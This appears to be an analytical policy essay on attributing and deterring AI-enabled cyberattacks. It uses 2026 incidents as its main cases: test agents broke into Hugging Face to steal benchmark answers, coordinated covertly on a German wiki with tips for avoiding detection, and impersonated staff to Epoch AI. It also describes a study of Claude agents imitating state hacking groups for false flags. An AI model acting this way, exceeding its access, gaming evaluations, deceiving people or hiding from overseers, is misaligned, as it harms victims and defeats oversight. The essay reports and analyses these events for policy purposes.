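Resellers put many people behind the same accounts. Some buy or steal access in bulk and sell it to users in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Tracing an attack to a reseller with 2,000 customers leaves 2,000 suspects, and investigators would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 38,000 to be 95% sure which customer was responsible. The reseller may not keep useful records, and has little reason to share any it has.

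Even the user may not know which model answered a request. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also relayed some of its users' requests. If a hacker chose Kimi to stay out of American records, their requests could therefore have ended up in Anthropic's logs, under a fraudulent account that appeared to be in Singapore.

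Users can also be wrong about which model they used. GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A customer who became a suspect and sincerely told the police he had used Claude would have sent them to the wrong company.

If a thief has copied a model's weights, there is no log of his use, so a search that finds no match is hard to interpret. Suppose that, before searching any logs, investigators think there is a 60% chance that the attacker used a hosted model, a 30% chance that he used an open-weight model, and a 10% chance that he used stolen weights or a secret government model. If he did use a hosted model, searching the providers' logs would reveal it nine times out of ten.

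If the search finds nothing, the chance that he used a hosted model falls to 13%. The chance that he used an open-weight model, which almost anyone could have run, is now 65%. The chance of stolen weights or a secret model rises to 22%, which might tempt a government to blame a capable rival even though an open-weight model is more likely. These results depend on made-up starting figures, but with other figures a missing log entry would usually still make a privately run open-weight model more likely.

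### Recognising a model or a group without logs

Investigators without logs can try to work out which model wrote the attacker's code. Bisztray and colleagues tested this on C programs in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025). Their classifier picked the right one of five models about 95% of the time and distinguished the closely related GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o about 98% of the time.

An investigator would face a harder problem, because the code may come from a model the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. The attacker might also edit the code or have a second model rewrite it. Models may also become more alike because companies train them on each other's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train Alibaba's Qwen models. A model trained this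 way may pick up some of Claude's coding habits. Even after identifying the model, the investigator would still need to find out who used it.

*Synthetic APTs* examines whether investigators could still recognise hacking groups by their habits if AI agents did the hacking. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for organised and often state-backed hackers. Balassone and colleagues told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five such groups, three from Russia, one from China and one from North Korea. Each imitation attacked two practice networks, facing each of two defending AI models on both, for a total of 20 experiments. The defender got a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

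The attackers won all ten experiments on a network modelled on a technology company, taking over between two and twelve machines. On the other network, which represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, internal barriers kept them out, and all ten attacks failed or ended in stalemate.

Balassone and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour with the public profiles that MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps of the groups. In the ten successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used also appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating.

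| Group imitated | Country | Techniques that matched the profile |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT28 | Russia | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT41 | China | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| APT44 | Russia | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 21 of 38 (55%) |

They conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups, and that anyone with access to a capable model could run false flag operations.

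The matches are weaker evidence than they look, because a match on a common technique does little to distinguish one group from another. The agents used only 4–34% of the relevant techniques in each group's profile, and all of them began with the same scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten successful attacks, they also took over the defenders' own monitoring software, a technique in none of the profiles. To deceive an analyst, an imitation of APT28 has to resemble APT28 more than it resembles the other groups, and the 71% figure doesn't measure that.

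Balassone and colleagues partly accept this, arguing that the agents make attribution difficult because they are too generic. That is a different problem from a false flag. As with any shared tool, investigators could tell from the habits that an AI agent was at work, but not whose it was, so the number of suspects would matter more.

The experiments have other limits:

- No working analysts tried to identify the attackers, so nobody knows how many the imitations would have fooled.
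- The agents didn't break in with targeted emails, build custom malware, encrypt their communications or cover their tracks. Real analysts often find clues in the emails and malware, as they did after the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.
- All the attackers used one model and one software framework. A preliminary check with a different framework gave similar results, but for only two of the five groups.
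- Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, which develops the framework and one of the defending models. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. The paper declares no competing interests.

Each agent ran on Claude and had written instructions telling it which group to imitate. Investigators with access to the provider's logs could easily have found those instructions and seen that the habits were fake. A careful attacker would therefore have good reason to run an open-weight model instead.

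### How long do a few providers keep the lead?

Hosted models give investigators the biggest advantage before open-weight models can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. On these estimates, a capability that first appeared in January would become available to anyone with suitable hardware sometime between April and September.

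These estimates are for general ability, and the gap could be longer or shorter for hacking. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months is specific to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't estimate how many of the companies that catch up would publish their weights.

Techniques for using the models also spread quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic described how GTG-1002 had automated its attacks. By September 2026 the company had seen every type of attacker it investigated, from state hackers to individuals, use the same approach. Free software such as PentAGI now provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

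Distillation may shorten the gap further. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude since February 2026, and several of them publish their models' weights. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that three US agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies the same week. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even when the conversations it was trained on contain little about them. The original model's safeguards don't carry over.

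Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this copying, and outsiders can't check most of its figures. Still, it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Restricting access may therefore delay copying as well as reduce the number of users.

Not all attackers switch to open-weight models as soon as they can. The hackers in Anthropic's reports kept using Claude, and some stole access to it, perhaps because it was better or more convenient than a model they could run themselves. But Anthropic can't count the attackers who have stopped using hosted models. Intelligence services have the skills to run their own models and much to lose from exposure, so they may prefer a slightly weaker model that no company can monitor.

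## How were the AI agent intrusions of 2026 traced to their makers?

In 2026 several AI developers learned that their own agents had entered other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody had ordered these intrusions, but they are still a useful check on the short-list argument, because only a few companies had agents capable of the most serious one. The developers also eventually admitted responsibility, so victims' first suspicions can be compared with what had happened.

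### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder ran code on its servers, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. On 16 July the company described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

By then it had used AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, in hours instead of days. It had concluded that an autonomous agent ran the whole campaign, apparently with software built for security research. It had first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

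Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agent. It mentioned two possibilities: a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither was right. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which took four more days to realise it:

- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. (The date comes from OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, working from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.)
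- On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network. Staff linked it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, but saw no connection to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July they found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It had already replaced two of them in its response to the break-in. It also told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server, and the same storage account, had turned up in its own investigation.
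- On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger prototype that the company used only for internal research. They had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them.

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents first used Hugging Face accounts in May. On 13 May an agent in training used an access key left exposed online to look for a missing file. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed keys and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the repository was connected to the July break-in.

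Hugging Face's records of the attack begin on 9 July. Its reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The agents had already used valid keys in May, so the company would have had little reason to notice them then.

OpenAI also missed chances to make the connection earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June staff traced suspicious traffic inside the research network to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. Staff shut the server down, and hacking tests resumed two days later. Each time, OpenAI could tell that its own agents were misbehaving, but it did not discover that they had broken into another company until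 after Hugging Face announced the attack.

### What the short list contributed

On 16 July, anyone using the five-step argument would have concluded that such a skilled agent probably came from one of a few leading developers. That would have been correct, but not enough to accuse any one of them.

Identifying the model wouldn't have been enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public, so an investigator who recognised its work would probably have suspected an OpenAI customer. The prototype would have been a much better clue, since only a few OpenAI staff used it, but outsiders had no samples of its work to compare with the attack.

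In both of its explanations, Hugging Face also assumed that somebody was misusing a model. Neither covered a developer losing control of its own test, and the list did not include OpenAI, the company responsible, even though it was one of the best-known AI companies in the world.

Suppose that, on 16 July, an investigator thought there was a 50% chance that the agent ran on a model from one of five leading developers, including OpenAI, all equally likely, and that, if it did, there was a 2% chance that the developer's own tests were responsible. She would then put the probability that OpenAI's tests were responsible at 0.2%. The name of an OpenAI server might be 10,000 times as likely to appear in the logs if OpenAI's tests were responsible as if they were not. Finding it would raise her estimate to 95%.

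If 50 developers had been capable instead of five, the same clue would have raised the probability that the suspected developer was responsible to only 67%. But a second clue, the matching access keys, would have raised it above 99% in either case if a match was also 100 times as likely when that developer was responsible as when it wasn't. These numbers are made up, but they show that the short list of capable developers could at most have saved investigators from having to find one more good clue.

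Even together, the two clues did not prove that OpenAI was responsible, because a hacker who had broken into its network and attacked from there could have left both. OpenAI could use its own records to rule that out, but Hugging Face could not.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, have since checked part of OpenAI's account and published a joint analysis of the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. METR (2026) confirms that OpenAI's own investigation was outside its remit, and says it took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but much less on whether OpenAI could have identified them sooner.

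Commentators also disagreed about who was to blame and how much of the attack humans had chosen. In The Korea Times, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea that an AI had gone rogue, because people at OpenAI had decided to switch off its safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought the agent had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". On either view the attack came from OpenAI's test, so it was easier to name the responsible company than to say whether anyone counted as the operator.

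### Messages on a German wiki

OpenAI identified itself in the Hugging Face case, but outsiders had to identify it in another. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers, to swap answers to a timed research task. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June alone.

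A moderator quickly noticed the posts, on 2 June, and started deleting them as spam, but he seems to have had no idea where they came from. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised AI agents. Reuters published the story on 4 September, more than three months after the agents began posting.

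OpenAI may have known for some of that time. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four said that efforts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and didn't belong in a report on it. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

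Much of the outsiders' evidence was circumstantial. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. But Azure has many other customers. If a quarter of the edits by any other company's agents would also have come from Azure, the likelihood ratio in favor of OpenAI is about 4. If five developers were equally likely before considering this evidence, OpenAI is only 50% likely to be the source.

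A more specific clue, according to SiliconANGLE, is that OpenAI employees began visiting the site after the agents stopped posting, presumably to see what had happened. Staff at another company would have had little reason to look at an obscure German wiki then. The clue would not have existed if OpenAI had not noticed the agents' activity and investigated.

Volunteers have since looked for more cases. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own AI agent search for odd names that other agents had given themselves and phrases they had reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki. Much of this lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written, but for most of the sites they could not tell which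 company had run the agents.

Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, said OpenAI had not contacted him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites*. OpenAI later began notifying affected organisations, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that it had notified more than 100 by 26 September.

### Who found out, and when

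Agents from makers other than OpenAI also got into outside systems. The table lists the main cases, giving the latest possible date where the exact date is unclear.

| Case | Intrusion | Source known | Victim or public told | How the source came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July (victim), 21 July (public) | OpenAI compared its evidence with the victim's |
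| OpenAI agents, DseWiki | May–July | reportedly weeks before September | 4 September | Outside researchers, then the press |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model, a further case | January | August | September | Anthropic |
| Meta model, unnamed company | before August | by 6 August | by 6 August | Press report, which Meta confirmed |
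| OpenAI agent, Australian government website | before mid-October | by mid-October | by mid-October | OpenAI acknowledged it and apologised |
| Unnamed developers' models, Indian organisations | before 15 October | before 15 October | 15 October (public) | The developers |
| Gemini agents run by Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI | from 20 October | by 2 November | on or after 2 November | The testing company |

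Google has also acknowledged an incident. Tom's Guide reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all blamed misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the first three intrusions by Anthropic's models. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, notes that the company attributed them to failures in the test environment. According to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an Israeli report citing Reuters, an early version of Claude also broke into outside systems in January, but Anthropic discovered this only in August, after an earlier review had missed it. So a developer can take seven months to find an intrusion even when it has the evidence and has looked for it.

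The Meta case became public through the press. Ticong (2026, *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test*) reported on 6 August that Meta was investigating the incident. According to Tom's Guide, Meta blamed Irregular, an outside testing firm, for accidentally giving the model internet access. The model then changed the internal systems of another company, which Meta has not named. When a contractor runs the test, some of the evidence about an attack may be in the contractor's records instead of the developer's.

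In India, too, the intrusions came to light through developers' own reports. On 15 October the government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that AI models being tested had read confidential records in Indian organisations' live systems. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that none of the victims had noticed, and that AI companies had reported every case. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* adds that the companies had found the intrusions in their own internal reviews. CERT-In named neither the companies nor the models, so the public does not know which developers were responsible.

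An evaluator can be in the same position as a developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests other companies' models, sometimes with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

In the most recent case, the victim noticed the attack but could not verify which model was responsible. The Polish report *Niewinny asystent?* (Geekweek, 2026) says that on 20 October about 40 agents began searching the website of the research group Epoch AI for administrator passwords and restricted test records. A company called Trajectory Labs had told the agents to find official answers to problems that did not exist and never to give up.

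Epoch's staff spotted the traffic and opened a "hotline" through which the agents could message them. Over three hours the agents sent 487 messages, along with 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up. Some agents claimed to be Epoch employees, and others engineers or auditors who needed the data. The messages did not help identify who had made the agents.

Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch says it has not independently confirmed this. Even if the claim is true, Google only made the model, while Trajectory Labs chose the task and ran the agents. Identifying the model alone would therefore have led investigators to blame the wrong company.

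### When the culprit wants to hide

In most of these cases, the best evidence was in the records of the developer or tester that ran the agents. Victims could often see what had happened, but they needed that company to tell them who had done it, and sometimes that anything had happened at all. Attribution therefore depended on the company checking its records, recognising the intrusion and reporting it.

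The developers' record of identifying their own agents looks better than it is, because the table includes only cases that came to light. An intrusion that no Indian victim noticed, and that the developer missed or kept secret, would still be unknown. The 14 websites that volunteers found may be a better guide to how well attribution works without a developer's help, and most of them remained untraced.

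These cases are also easier to trace than a deliberate attack would be, because nobody was trying to protect OpenAI from blame. The agents did hide some of their activity. They encrypted much of the code they used against Hugging Face, and some of the messages on DseWiki contained tips for avoiding detection. But OpenAI preserved the files the agents left behind, and on 20 July it called the victim and asked it to cancel the stolen keys.

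Without it, Hugging Face might still have worked out whose server was in its logs. It would then have had good reason to suspect OpenAI, but OpenAI could have denied everything or deleted its records. An attacker who planned ahead could also have kept the server's name out of the logs or planted the name of a rival's server.

CERT-In's advisory also covers deliberate attackers. CERT-In found in its own investigations that criminals were using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money, and that intrusions that once took days now took a few hours. Developers' reports would be little help if such attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

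The accidents of 2026 may make deliberate attacks harder to prove. Before July, a company that said its AI had hacked someone without orders would have sounded ridiculous, but several companies have since said so, and it was apparently true. If nine in ten intrusions by a developer's own agents are accidents, proving that the agents came from a particular developer leaves only a 10% chance that anyone there ordered the attack. To be 95% sure that someone did, investigators would need further evidence that is 171 times more likely to appear if the attack was ordered than if it was an accident.

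That evidence would have to come from the agents' instructions, which the developer holds. A government that ran an attack from its own laboratory could release convincing test records and apologise. Press thought nobody would believe a rogue commander had set off Hezbollah's bomb, but a rogue agent is now a much more plausible excuse.

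## Can the few who hold the capability be punished?

Identifying the culprit deters attacks only if the culprit is then punished. How hard that is depends on who the culprit is. A state can retaliate, and a company can sometimes truthfully say that nobody ordered the attack.

### Named and still active

Since 2023 the United States has publicly attributed two long hacking campaigns to China. The groups behind them are usually called Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, names Microsoft gave them.

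The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into the networks of at least nine American phone companies, according to a White House count in December 2024. The hackers collected call records and reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company it accused of direct involvement, and that August agencies from 13 countries issued a joint warning that named two more companies. The hacking seems to have continued. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the group had broken into the email of US House committee staff.

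The sanctions froze any assets that Juxinhe held in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it. That is a mild penalty for a contractor whose important customer is Chinese intelligence. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration had dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to avoid upsetting a trade truce. If so, the government was confident enough of the sponsor to prepare a penalty but decided that imposing it was not worth the risk to the truce.

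Volt Typhoon is more worrying, because its targets include power, water and transport systems that hold few secrets worth stealing. In February 2024 US agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis, and had been inside some networks for at least five years. The FBI had just removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers, which was denial rather than punishment. Within a year, security researchers saw the group rebuilding its network. The United States announced no indictments or sanctions specifically over Volt Typhoon in 2024 or 2025.

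According to a Wall Street Journal report from April 2025, Chinese officials came close to admitting the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a meeting in Geneva, and the Americans present took this as a warning about US support for Taiwan. A government that uses its access as a threat wants its rival to know who has it, so the five-step argument's assumption that attackers want to stay hidden doesn't hold in such cases.

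The states most likely to have a scarce AI capability are rich and well armed, so anyone who punishes them should expect retaliation. Weaker culprits are easier to punish, but punishing them does not always work better. In September 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over the cyberattack on its government services, about the harshest peaceful response available to it. Days later it blamed Iran for another cyberattack, on its border-control system.

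These are all cases in which deterrence failed, and successes are harder to see. Siebens and Pytlak recall that a US strategy report produced under a 2017 presidential order aimed for a lasting reduction in lesser hacking and a "continued absence" of cyberattacks serious enough to count as a use of force. The second aim suggests that officials thought the threat of war was already preventing such attacks. Perhaps it was, although rivals may also have had no reason to launch one in peacetime. Siebens and Pytlak want governments to decide in advance which acts they will punish and what they are really willing to do about each, so that rivals don't have to guess from past inaction.

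Other specialists would also like a clearer threat. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important, but not among the six most cost-effective items. Theft of model weights would probably be harder to deter than the phone hacking, since the thief gains more and there is no public evidence that the penalty would be heavier.

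### When nobody gave the order

Companies are much easier to punish than foreign governments. OpenAI has offices, bank accounts and a great deal to lose in American courts, and it has admitted that its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession attached if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

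The agents were not employees, which makes it difficult to hold the company criminally liable. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. One part of the act covers reckless damage, but only when the access itself was intentional. American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit for the company's benefit, because the law treats the employee's intention as the company's. If no employee intended the intrusion, there is no intention to attribute to the company.

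Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks a charge is possible for repeat incidents. In his view, only the first company whose agents did this could claim not to have known it could happen.

Kajunju's argument seems better suited to proving carelessness than intent. A haulage company that sends out lorries with bad brakes knows that one may crash, but it does not know which car the lorry will hit and does not want the crash. The hacking law requires knowledge of a particular unauthorised entry. The argument would be much stronger if staff watched an agent break in and let it continue. An incident on 20 September comes somewhat close to this. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California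 alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. It would matter a great deal what those reviewers knew during the two hours.

Legislators could change the test. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. Prosecutors don't need to prove that the directors knew about the bribe, and the company's only defence is to show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

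Civil liability is usually easier to establish than criminal liability. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Investigators have found carelessness in several of these cases. But civil law mostly makes companies pay for harm done, and a break-in that exposes a few test datasets causes little measurable loss.

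The threat of liability also works differently when a developer's agents escape by accident. The developer did not weigh the gain from hacking against the punishment, so a heavier penalty can't deter it from hacking, but can lead it to spend more on containing its agents. A developer that ordered an attack and then called it an accident would face the same modest penalty as for a real accident, unless investigators could prove the order.

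### Where the inquiries stand

The most advanced case is California's. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state claims unfair competition, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its agents entered other people's systems without permission. It also claims public nuisance, arguing that unsafe testing threatens the public more than it benefits them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to hack Hugging Face.

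California is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more than the fines. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

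Two days later Arizona announced a criminal investigation. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* says it concerns the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents" and covers OpenAI and other companies the state has not named. The investigation may not lead to charges.

Other American actions are at earlier stages:

- In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.
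- Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law, as Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports.
- Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.
- In a private lawsuit from September, the plaintiff asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes the claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the case has no merit.

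Australia has gone further in making new rules but has done less to punish. In June an OpenAI agent collecting public health statistics got into private files on a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had read patient records. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that the government does not expect OpenAI to face consequences.

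On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the recommendations include mandatory reporting and the possible failure-to-prevent offence, and the government also plans a regulator that can impose large penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

By late November 2026 no company had publicly faced a criminal charge, paid a fine or reached a settlement over any of the year's intrusions. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of penalties so far is weak evidence of what will eventually happen. But a developer deciding today how much to spend on containment has no example of a penalty to go by.

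### People whom punishment does not frighten

In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Two days later a French prosecutor publicly explained what he had done. Investigators had very few possible culprits and a clear answer, but being easy to identify did not deter Lubitz because he meant to die.

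In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that any large population includes a few people who would destroy on a huge scale even at great cost to themselves, for example out of hatred, nihilism or delusion. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual". Most of them can do only limited harm today. If a technology made mass destruction easy for one person or a small group, he argues, some of them would use it, and civilisation would probably be devastated unless the police could reliably stop people before they acted.

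The number of people who hold a capability matters for a reason unrelated to attribution. Suppose one person in a million would use it for mass harm whatever the punishment. If q is that share and N people have the capability, the chance that at least one of them would use it this way is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

| People with the capability | Expected number whom no punishment would deter | Chance of at least one |
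|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

Better forensics would not change these figures, since these people would attack even if they were certain to be caught. Cutting the pool from 10 million to 5,000 would reduce their expected number by a factor of 2,000, which is the best argument for keeping a very dangerous capability scarce.

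The one-in-a-million share is invented, and nobody knows the real one. It would also vary between pools. Providers can screen the people they give access to, which should lower the share, but people who want to do harm will try harder than others to get in. Screening also misses people, as it missed Lubitz, and as the US Army's screening missed Bruce Ivins if the Department of Justice was right about him. The table counts people, so a programme with 200 partner organisations does not belong in the top row if each partner gives access to a hundred staff.

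Bostrom's argument also applies much better to some capabilities than to others. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible would get more from help with a pathogen than from a tool that breaks into web servers. Companies that restrict a hacking model are mostly dealing with thieves and spies, who do care about getting caught.

Ordinary insiders belong to that larger, deterrable group, and prosecutors can charge them quickly. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room at the company's offices, Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that cameras recorded the engineer near the room several times, and that someone had used a chatbot account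 linked to his spouse to ask about a recorder with the same unique hardware address.

If the allegations are true, the case took weeks instead of years and involved no dispute about intent. It also resembles the earlier cases in two details. The room was for executives and their assistants, so a list of its intended users would have left out the engineer, and the chatbot account was not in his name.

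After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. The regulator was relying on denial, and an AI company could do the same by requiring a second person to approve any use of a model with its safeguards switched off. Unlike the threat of prison, this would also make some accidents less likely.

### Asking the suspect for the evidence

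The few developers with these capabilities are private companies, and they hold most of the evidence against themselves. California relied on OpenAI for its count of incidents. The state says the company admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had told the public about 27 incidents. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

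Australia depended on OpenAI to learn that its systems had been breached. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 19 June and says OpenAI had noted it by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after noting it, in an email to a public inbox. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, but apparently nobody mentioned the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have since conceded to the Australian parliament that they can currently choose whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

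A government that wants these reports has to be careful about punishing what they reveal. If outsiders would discover one in five hidden intrusions, reporting is cheaper on average only when the fine for a concealed intrusion is more than five times the fine for a reported one, because a company that reports is certain to be fined. If outsiders would discover only one in fifty, the fine for concealment has to be more than fifty times as large. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would also encourage reporting.

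Fining companies for concealment doesn't help if they never look for problems. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed putting independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That would reduce dependence on the companies for information more than a reporting duty does. But a company planning a deliberate attack would presumably hide it from the experts.

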